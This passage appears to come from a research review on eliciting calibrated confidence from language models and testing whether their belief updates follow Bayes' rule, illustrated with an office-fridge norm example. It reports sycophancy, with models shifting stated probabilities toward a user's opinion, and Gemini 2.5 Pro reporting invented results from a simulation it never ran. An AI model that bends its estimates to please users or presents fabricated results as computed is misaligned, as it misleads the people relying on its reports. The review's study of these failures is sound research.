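An experimenter can also ask the model to state its confidence in a norm, which takes only one run. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, trace the method's popularity to Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that training on human preferences can make token probabilities less well calibrated, and that confidence stated in words was often better calibrated. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of asking and found that models were overconfident. Most of this research is about factual questions, where only the confidence in one answer matters, whereas a reference posterior has a weight for every candidate norm.

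### What each format leaves out

Suppose a model's weights match the reference posterior after the three fridge cases. The format of the question limits how much of that posterior the model's reply can convey:

| The experimenter asks for | The model replies | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest norm and a score | consent 88% | how the other 12% is divided |
| The two likeliest norms with scores | consent 88%, ownership 10% | how the last 2% is divided |
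| A distribution over the four norms | consent 88%, ownership 10%, label 1%, open fridge 1% | norms that aren't on the list |
| A phrase for each norm, on a ten-step scale | consent "highly likely", the others "no chance" | that ownership is nine times as probable as label |

A single score is least useful when the cases leave several norms plausible. A score of 88% limits norm entropy to between 0.53 and 0.72 bits, and the probability of "violation" for unlabelled food taken after asking to between 0.10 and 0.20. After case 2, a score of 47% for the consent norm is consistent with an entropy from 1.00 to 1.84 bits and a probability of "violation" from 0.10 to 0.52.

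### Rating each norm separately

The experimenter can ask the model how confident it is in each of the four norms, using a separate conversation for each. The ratings should sum to one only if the prompt says that exactly one of the listed norms holds.

Even then, the total may be too high. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows nothing about an actor but assigns 60% to his having been born in 1980 and 60% to 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a claim's presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. To test this, they gave Qwen3 8B ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, asked about each answer separately, and measured confidence by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The ten confidences often added up to more than one, and the average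 total was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.

A list of norms in the prompt could have the same effect. A model that would never have proposed the label norm may give it 30% once the experimenter mentions it. The experimenter can check for this by adding a norm that all three cases contradict, such as "taking another's food is a violation only if you asked first". With the usual 10% label noise, this norm's weight in the reference posterior is about 0.001, so any substantial weight in the model's answers probably comes from the mention.

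Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing each confidence by the total, if the total is above one:

$$\hat w_n = \frac{c_n}{\max\left(1, \sum_m c_m\right)}$$

The full method averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 on two sets of short factual questions.

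Dividing the ratings by their total is correct if mentioning a claim multiplies the model's confidence in it by the same factor for every competing claim. That can't be true when one norm dominates. After case 3, the reference posterior for the consent norm is 88%, so a factor above 1.14 would push it past 100%. If a model rates the consent norm at 95%, ownership at 40%, label at 15% and the open fridge at 10%, the ratings total 160%, which would expose the model to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Dividing by the total removes that problem but lowers the consent norm to 59%, which is further from the reference posterior than the original 95%.

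The full method also gives less weight to alternatives that don't contradict the main claim. "Never take another's food" implies "never take another's labelled food", so a program that checks for contradictions may not treat the ownership and label norms as rivals. They are rivals only as complete descriptions of what the office forbids, so the wording of each norm should make clear that it is meant as a complete description.

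### Stating a whole distribution

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. Wang, Ma and Liu instead had the model list all the plausible answers and give them probabilities that sum to one. They compared this with asking for one score and with asking for the two best answers, on three multiple-choice tests. The figures are average gaps between confidence and accuracy:

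| Model | One score | Two best answers | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Much of the reduction in the gap came from requiring the confidences to sum to one. Without that requirement, Qwen3 4B's gap rose back to 0.39. On the multiple-choice tests, having a program divide the confidences by their total afterwards gave smaller gaps than having the model adjust them by reasoning, for both models Wang and colleagues checked, though it was slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They had expected reasoning to work better.

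For open-ended questions, they added the option "None of the above". Removing it increased Qwen3 4B's gap from 0.33 to 0.50. A fridge prompt could also include "some other norm", so that the model could assign probability to norms outside the list. The reference posterior has no likelihood for an unspecified norm, so the experimenter would have to rescale the model's weights on the four listed norms before comparing them with the posterior.

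Asking for a distribution can also do harm. On olympiad mathematics problems, where a model usually reaches one answer, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and increased the gap from 0.24 to 0.31. Norm learning from a few cases is more like the multiple-choice tests, because several answers fit.

But Wang and colleagues scored only the probability of the top answer, not how the model divided the rest. A reply of 88%, 10%, 1% and 1% would have scored the same as one of 88%, 4%, 4% and 4%. The format probably gives a better weight for the leading norm, but a norm experiment also needs accurate weights for the other norms, and those are untested.

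### Probability words

Some experimenters ask the model for words instead of numbers because people find words natural. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the scale from the table above, whose ten phrases each cover ten percentage points, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The ownership, label and open-fridge norms all fall in the lowest step. If the experimenter replaced each phrase with the middle of its range, norm entropy would be 0.85 bits instead of 0.63.

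If the prompt doesn't define the words, the experimenter has to know what the model means by them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers 19 models gave for 11 expressions of probability with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

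Asking for an explanation made each model's numbers more consistent but increased the differences between models. In another test, each model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned the word back. Most models recovered roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. An experimenter should therefore convert a model's words using that model's own numbers, after checking that those numbers are stable.

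Even this may not be enough, because Petridis and colleagues tested the words in isolation. They cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it described a statement the models judged true. "Likely" could then stand for a higher probability when a model applies it to the consent norm than when it applies it to the label norm.

### Confidence near the maximum

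A more basic problem is that many small models report almost the same confidence every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, 92% of the ratings were 95 or higher. Two of the models never reported a confidence below 50. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found an average confidence of 98.8 for a commercial model that runs on users' own devices, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

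When Cacioli also tried the ten-phrase scale, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. This may be because the prompt asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, but came before the question, when there was no answer yet. The original version of the scale showed the model an answer it had already given. Small changes in wording can also stop a model from stating any confidence. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) rephrased its prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for fewer than 5% of the items in three of five datasets.

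Across Cacioli's models, average confidence was still higher on easier questions, with a correlation of 0.50. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to report the uncertainty that shows up when it answers the same question repeatedly. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and used the number of correct answers to set a target confidence between 5% and 95%. The planned version of the training used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high and its confidence became no more informative. A second version used all the questions and worked better. The model was right 77% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, and 22% of the time when it reported 5%. But it reported almost no other values, so it would have no way to give two norms 47% each.

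These are small models, and Cacioli used one simple prompt with greedy decoding. He notes that other researchers found more varied confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Wang and colleagues also found that asking for a distribution makes models less overconfident.

Updating is very hard to test when the model's reported confidence is already near 100%. Suppose a model assigns 95% to the consent norm and 5% to the ownership norm after case 2. Case 3 should multiply the odds by nine, from 19:1 to 171:1, which raises the consent norm only to 99.4%. A model that reports round numbers may repeat "95%", and the experimenter can't tell whether the case had any effect. If the model reports 100%, the odds are infinite and no further case can change them. High confidence can also make a model look better than it is. If every case in the test points to the same norm, the reference posterior ends up near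 1, and a model that always reports 95% will be close to it. Tests therefore need reference posteriors in the middle of the scale and some cases that should lower the model's confidence.

A stated confidence also may not be a probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. A reply of "95%" for the consent norm might therefore mean that the model is ready to answer with that norm, rather than that the other three norms have a combined probability of 5%.

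### Asking for several estimates

People can make better estimates by averaging several of their own guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this works for language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang compared asking the model for a single probability with asking it for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average.

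Asking for five estimates had mixed effects. One task told the model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error on this task by about 10 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Sonnet 5.5. On problems that supplied the base rate and the accuracy of a test, direct answers were already almost exactly right, and asking for five estimates added about one point of error for Sonnet 5.5.

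The harm seems to come from asking for the weights rather than from using them. In a later experiment, requesting weights increased the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 points. Weighting the estimates instead of taking a plain average of them changed the error by only about 0.05 points. In a small pilot with four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 11 to 19 points when it gave five estimates freely. It fell to 7 points when the model committed to one estimate first and then gave five in ascending order. The pilot is too small to recommend this format, but it suggests that the order of the request matters.

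Five estimates of the consent norm's weight also don't give a distribution over norms. Their average doesn't show how the remaining weight is divided among the other norms. Their spread doesn't measure norm entropy either, because a model could give 47% five times in a row while being very unsure which norm holds.

### Separate questions about prior, likelihood and posterior

In the most demanding format, the experimenter asks the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, in order to compare the stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior and likelihoods.

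Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used these questions to repeat experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked each model for the probability that the man was the doctor, then told it that one of the two had performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

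In at least 99% of the runs, the models put the probability that a nurse would operate at exactly 0%. Bayes' rule then implies that the person who operated is certainly the doctor, whatever the prior. A second study, about a pilot and a flight attendant, had the same problem, with 75% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89% of Claude's at 95% or higher. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models updated about as well as people in practice, although in a more rigid, rule-based way. The evidence for good updating is weak, because a program with the single rule "whoever operated is the doctor" would also score well.

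Claude's posteriors depended on the order of the questions. They were all 100% when the hospital questions about likelihoods came first, but their median was 95% when those questions came last. A Bayesian learner's posterior would not depend on when someone asked about the likelihoods. Asking each question in a separate conversation would avoid the problem.

After the pilot questions, the models also judged a "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On seven-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used base rates themselves. The models' answers in the hospital study suggest another explanation. If no nurse performs surgery, then the man and the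 woman are certainly both doctors, and Person X is wrong. That would justify a low rating for accuracy, but it would hardly justify Claude giving the lowest possible rating for fairness in every run.

A fridge experiment would hit the same ceiling if the model assumed that bystanders never make mistakes. Stating the 10% error rate in the prompt avoids this if the model uses that rate.

### A posterior from the model's own answers

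Atwell and colleagues use such questions to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. For a claim $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, they ask for five probabilities: those of $X$, of $E$, of $X$ given $E$, of $E$ given $X$, and of $E$ given that $X$ is false. They compare the stated posterior with

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

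The formula leaves out the stated probability of $E$, because the other answers already determine it.

For the fridge, let $X$ be the consent norm and $E$ the "permitted" verdict in case 3. The prior is 0.47 and $P(E \mid X)$ is 0.9. The probability of the verdict if the consent norm is false, $P(E \mid \neg X)$, is harder to estimate because the model has to average over the other three norms by their current weights, which gives 0.11. If the model used only the open-fridge norm, it would output 0.9, and the formula would give no update. With more than two candidate norms, it is better to ask for the likelihood under each one.

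Atwell and colleagues tested six models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. When they asked for each probability with one direct question, the root-mean-square error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. They also tried asking how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true. This increased the error for five of the six models, and more than doubled it for GPT-4o mini, so asking a model to predict its own samples is a poor substitute for sampling it.

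They then added an opinion in favour of the claim and attributed it either to a third party or to the user. Compared with no opinion, the user's opinion raised the log odds by an average of 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Those shifts would raise a probability of 50% to 54%, 60% and 76%. A third party's opinion had most of the same effect on GPT-4o mini, but only the user's opinion mattered for the Llama model.

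An opinion can be legitimate evidence, so Atwell and colleagues include the third party as a control. The control is imperfect because a user may know more about the situation than a stranger does. If someone who has worked in the office for ten years says "I think you have to ask first", the model has a good reason to favour the consent norm. The same statement from an experimenter doesn't give it a good reason, so experimenters should keep such hunches out of the prompt.

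Social pressure increased the error when the model had already moved too far towards the claim, but usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. For GPT-4o mini, the two effects nearly cancelled out on average. Suppose a model's own prior and likelihoods imply 0.88 for the consent norm after case 3, but it states 0.70. If the user then favours that norm and the model states 0.85, its error falls from 0.18 to 0.03, even though it has learned nothing more from the labelled cases.

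## Belief updating tested against a known or self-derived posterior

After case 3 of the fridge example, the consent norm's weight should rise from 0.47 to 0.88. A model might leave it near 0.47, push it to 0.97, or raise the ownership norm's weight instead. Researchers compare these errors by measuring how far the model's weights are from the reference posterior.

### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p_n$ is a norm's weight in the reference posterior and $q_n$ is the model's weight for it, then

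$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_n p_n \log_2 \frac{p_n}{q_n}$$

The result is zero when the two sets of weights are equal. A model that ignores case 3 keeps the weights it had after case 2. For ownership, label, consent and open fridge, the four terms are then −0.22, −0.02, 0.79 and 0.01, which add up to 0.56 bits. Other errors give other values:

| What the model does with case 3 | Weight of consent | Weight of ownership | Norm entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
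|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Counts it twice | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Swaps consent and ownership | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 2.48 |
| Reports 100% for consent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |

The model that swaps the two norms has exactly the right norm entropy, so checking only whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate would miss the error. KL divergence detects the error but doesn't show whether a model updated too much or too little, so it is best reported alongside norm entropy.

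The figure in the last row, 1.75 bits, depends on an arbitrary minimum weight. KL divergence is infinite if a model gives zero weight to a norm that the reference posterior still supports. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by raising any weight below one in a million to that value, and the table does the same. With a minimum of one in a thousand, the figure would drop to 0.56 bits, the same as for ignoring the case. A high average KL divergence may therefore come mostly from a few answers in which the model rounded a weight to zero.

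### Dutch books within and across conversations

Before measuring any distance, Filbry and colleagues tested whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. They took questions about future events from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and asked for a number between 0 and 1. They checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one;
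- an event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes;
- two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

If a model's probabilities break any of these rules, someone can use them to price a set of bets that the model is certain to lose money on, called a Dutch book. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. If each bet pays $1, someone could sell the model both for $1.23 and would owe it exactly $1. The model also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of Donbass but only a 60% chance of controlling at least 70%.

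When each question had its own conversation, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions were in the same conversation, the rates fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation of their beliefs that is shared across conversations.

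The test is strict because it counts any discrepancy, however small. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone could make a model break the rule about equivalent descriptions. One of the pairs also isn't quite equivalent, because a court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down. The single-conversation test is easier to pass, since a model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100%. Coherent weights for the four fridge norms in one reply are therefore weak evidence that the model would give similar weights in a new conversation.

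### Twenty Questions and the self-derived posterior

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues first had models play 20 Questions, where the player identifies an animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody has a table of the correct probability of "yes" for every animal and question, so they derived the reference posterior from the model's own judgements:

1. The model proposes a list of animals, which all start with equal weight.
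2. After each answer, it gives the probability that each animal fits all the answers so far. Dividing by the total gives its implied posterior.
3. In separate prompts, it gives the probability of each individual answer for each animal. Multiplying these together and dividing by the total gives the self-derived posterior.

For the fridge, step 3 is the same calculation that gave the consent norm 0.88, but the question in step 2 would need different wording. The ownership norm doesn't fit case 3, so a model asked whether that norm fits every verdict should answer no. The norm should still get a weight of 0.10, because bystanders make mistakes.

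Five open-weight models played 40 games without reasoning. Their implied posteriors differed greatly from the self-derived ones after only a few questions. Filbry and colleagues also ran a Bayesian player that chose its own questions. By the end, every model gave the true animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than this player did, and the weakest models gave it a probability close to zero.

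Three of the models could also reason before answering, and all three had a much lower KL divergence when they did. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, the experimenters used token probabilities when reasoning was off and stated probabilities when it was on, so some of the improvement may come from the change in how they measured probabilities.

The self-derived posterior may also be wrong. Multiplying the answers' probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. But a model that is unsure whether jerboas are nocturnal will be unsure about "Is it active at night?" and "Does it sleep during the day?" for the same reason. If it gives each "yes" a probability of 0.7, multiplication gives 0.49, although the correct probability that both answers are "yes" is close to 0.7. Compared with this posterior, a sensible player would seem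 to update too little.

### ProteinWorld and the known posterior

Filbry and colleagues built a second test, ProteinWorld, in which they could compute the correct posterior. Each world has eight invented proteins with invented properties, and the model must use up to six measurements to work out which protein someone has found. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of every property for every protein, and the results so far. The model replies with a probability for each protein both with and without reasoning, so the comparison between the two is cleaner than in 20 Questions.

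In a small example with four proteins, one measurement was −1.47. Its probability density was 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. With equal priors, Xylocorein's posterior is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It favored the right protein but updated much too little, giving odds of about 2 to 1 when the evidence supported 29 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got 0.967.

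The full results were similar. Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the likeliest protein but assigned it too much or too little probability, and the weaker models did no better than guessing. With reasoning, the KL divergence was close to zero after any number of measurements. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or calculations that ran out of space. The models also often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

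In a harder version, the properties depended on each other in ways that leave no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation. Without a way to run code, it described one anyway and reported invented results. In the example below, the last column gives the KL divergence calculated from the four weights:

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | KL divergence (bits) |
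|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | less than 0.01 |

With reasoning alone, the model moved towards the wrong protein. When told not to simulate, it chose the right one but ruled out two others that together had a probability of 0.42, and no later measurement could have restored their probability. With code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its answer came very close to the reference posterior.

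ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate a posterior when the prompt supplies everything the calculation needs. The equivalent fridge prompt would list the four norms with a prior of 0.25 each, state which actions each norm forbids and give the 10% error rate. ProteinWorld doesn't test whether a model that sees only three labelled cases can supply the norms, the priors and the error rate itself.

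A good posterior also may not lead to good predictions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden structure and accumulating evidence, and their updates sometimes matched the Bayesian posterior, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome. A model might likewise give the consent norm the correct posterior probability of 0.88 and still give the wrong probability of "violation" for the next case.

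### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models, which have had no instruction tuning, by reading token probabilities. In one example, the text says that the writer prefers "reading social observers", and the model must complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, they compared two numbers:

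$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The expected update comes from how probable the model finds the evidence after a statement that the favourite author is Austen, or Shakespeare. The observed update is the change in the log odds of the two names when the evidence comes first. By Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. The table shows the smaller and larger model that Imran and colleagues list for each family:

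| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
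| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of parameter count. But the coefficient doesn't measure the size of the updates, so the slope is also needed. A model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. Every slope was below 0.5, so the models updated too little. At a slope of 0.48, case 3 would multiply the odds of consent against ownership by about 2.9 instead of nine. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, judged by its own likelihoods.

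The low slopes may exaggerate the problem. The expected update depends on the probability of a whole phrase, which varies with wording as well as meaning. Random error in the expected update flattens the regression line, so even a model that updated correctly could have a slope below 1. Imran and colleagues do not determine the cause, but they found that slopes were lower when the evidence was a less probable phrase. They also caution that the probability of a phrase may not be a good measure of the beliefs a model acts on.

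### Coin flips and the order of the evidence

Coin flips are a simpler test because the posterior depends only on how many heads and tails have come up. Filbry and colleagues cite a study of biased coins by Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, whose title is its conclusion. Falck and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' uncertainty about a coin shrank too slowly.

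Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, try to reconcile such findings. They accept that models violate Bayes' rule, since changing the order of the examples changes the predictions. They then ask how much these violations cost, measured as the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of those predictions over all orders, then

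$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \parallel q^g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \parallel \bar q) + J$$

where $J$ is the extra cost of using one order instead of the average. In the fridge example, the correct probability of "violation" for unlabelled food taken after asking is 0.18 after three cases. A model that gives 0.28 when the cases come in one order and 0.08 in another is right on average, so the first term is zero. But anyone who runs only one order pays an average of 0.06 bits.

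Chlon and colleagues read the token probabilities of Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B after sequences of zeros and ones, mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid zero probabilities. After 256 symbols, the average KL divergence for a single ordering of the symbols was 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 for the 14B. With four possible symbols, the averages were 0.039 and 0.022. The 7B model did worse on number sequences generated by a regression line, but improved from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs of numbers to 0.13 after 100.

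After 256 symbols, almost any reasonable method gives similar predictions, so short sequences are a better test of whether a model is Bayesian. After a single 1, a learner that uses the observed frequency predicts another 1 with certainty, while the Bayesian reference gives it a probability of 0.75. After four binary symbols, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over orders, were only 0.011 bits from the Bayesian reference and 0.13 bits closer to it than to the observed frequency.

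The comparison doesn't show that the models weigh hypotheses about the coin. Chlon and colleagues also tried a rule that adds one to each count before calculating the frequency, and it fitted the models almost as well. They point out that this rule is itself Bayesian, with a different prior, but a model could learn to smooth its counts without weighing any hypotheses. Counting isn't enough in the fridge example, because two violations and one permitted action can support different norms depending on which foods had labels and who had asked.

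Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to how models encode each token's position. Restarting the position numbers at each example, without changing the examples, cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21. Small networks trained with no position information showed almost no variation. They recommend averaging over orders only when order is irrelevant to the task. Order is relevant if a fridge prompt leaves open whether the office's rule may have changed, because a contradictory verdict then means something different in last place than in first.

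### Too much movement and too little

Researchers can look for overreaction even without knowing the likelihoods. The martingale property also holds for a Bayesian learner's weights, so its movement has to match the uncertainty it removes. If a hypothesis has probability $\pi_t$ after $t$ cases, then on average over the verdicts the learner expects,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\big] = \pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

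Before case 3, the learner gives the consent norm a probability of 0.47, which will rise to 0.88 if the verdict is "permitted" or fall to 0.09 if it is "violation". The two sides of the equation, expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty, both equal 0.156. If a model's movement over many cases is greater than its reduction in uncertainty, the model is reacting to noise or to evidence it has already used.

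*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to reasoning models optimising biochemical designs. Prior information helped the models less than expected. The test showed that they overreacted to the first results, which seem to have overwritten most of the prior, and that their later updates were closer to what the data justified. This ruled out the possibility that they had clung to the prior and ignored the data. A model might similarly abandon a sensible prior about shared fridges after one labelled case, and an experimenter who looked only at the final weights could miss this.

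Other studies found that models update their beliefs too little. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B what cards its poker opponent held. They compared 1,084 of its answers with one posterior that used only the visible cards and another that also used the opponent's bets. The answers were closer to the card-only posterior, as if the bets had little effect on them. The difference was small: 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence.

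In Vitali and Banaji's hospital experiment, GPT-4o's stated posteriors also tended to be lower than those implied by its own priors and likelihoods. This is weak evidence of caution, because the implied posterior was nearly always 100%, where any error has to be downward.

### When inconsistent updates work better

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of having a model incorporate evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method elicits a model's priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplies them, and measures the KL divergence between the result and the model's updated beliefs. Some ways of updating were almost exactly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task itself.

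Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to inaccurate probabilities can still give a wrong posterior. For example, a model might estimate that bystanders get a verdict right 60% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Its likelihoods then imply a weight of 0.39 for the consent norm after three cases. If it answers 0.80, that answer is inconsistent with its likelihoods but much closer to the correct 0.88. A large gap between a model's updated weights and its self-derived posterior may therefore reflect bad likelihoods rather than bad weights.

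### Training models to update

Developers can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian learner. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2026) does this, and *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies the resulting models in detail. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each of these features.

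Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant and another on the flights the user actually preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the token probabilities of the three flight numbers. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, the copy trained on the user's preferred flights 69%, and Gemma without either training about as often as chance (33%).

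This score favours the copy that learned from the assistant's own recommendations, but that copy's errors were also closer to the Bayesian assistant's ranking. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61 against 0.30). This is probably because the assistant's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far, whereas the user's actual preference in an early round may be impossible to predict, so training on it rewards lucky guesses.

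Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activations, then used the exact formula to compute the best recommendation from those beliefs. For the copy with the Bayesian teacher, the computed recommendations agreed with the assistant 86% of the time, only two points more than the copy's own recommendations did. For the other copy, agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, so it had learned more about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers inserted a different belief into the activations, the first copy changed its recommendations largely as it should, while the second hardly did better than chance.

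The training made both copies put too much probability on their preferred flight compared with the assistant, and the experimenters had to sharpen the assistant's probabilities considerably before comparing them with the copies' probabilities. The training data contained only the assistant's top choice, so a flight that barely ranked first looked the same as one with nearly all the probability. Training on the most likely fridge norm would have a similar drawback, because the consent norm would be the correct answer whether its weight was 0.51 or 0.88.

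Atwell and colleagues cite evidence that training a language model on an optimal Bayesian model's predictions also helps it on other tasks. In the flight task, however, the four features never change, so the model only has to learn how much each one matters. In a new office, it would also have to work out which features of an action the norm depends on.

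## What experiments on norms and hidden rules show

NormGym, the benchmark with 50 arbitrary norms by Li and colleagues, sets models this harder task. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, where five to nine other agents already follow a norm. It has to reach a target, such as a seat, and then leave. Nobody tells it the norm, but when an agent breaks it, a red cross appears next to that agent for one step. The norms come in four families:

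- access, such as leaving only by the left door;
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns;
- coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag;
- allocation, such as a separate seating area for each of three groups, which wear different colours.

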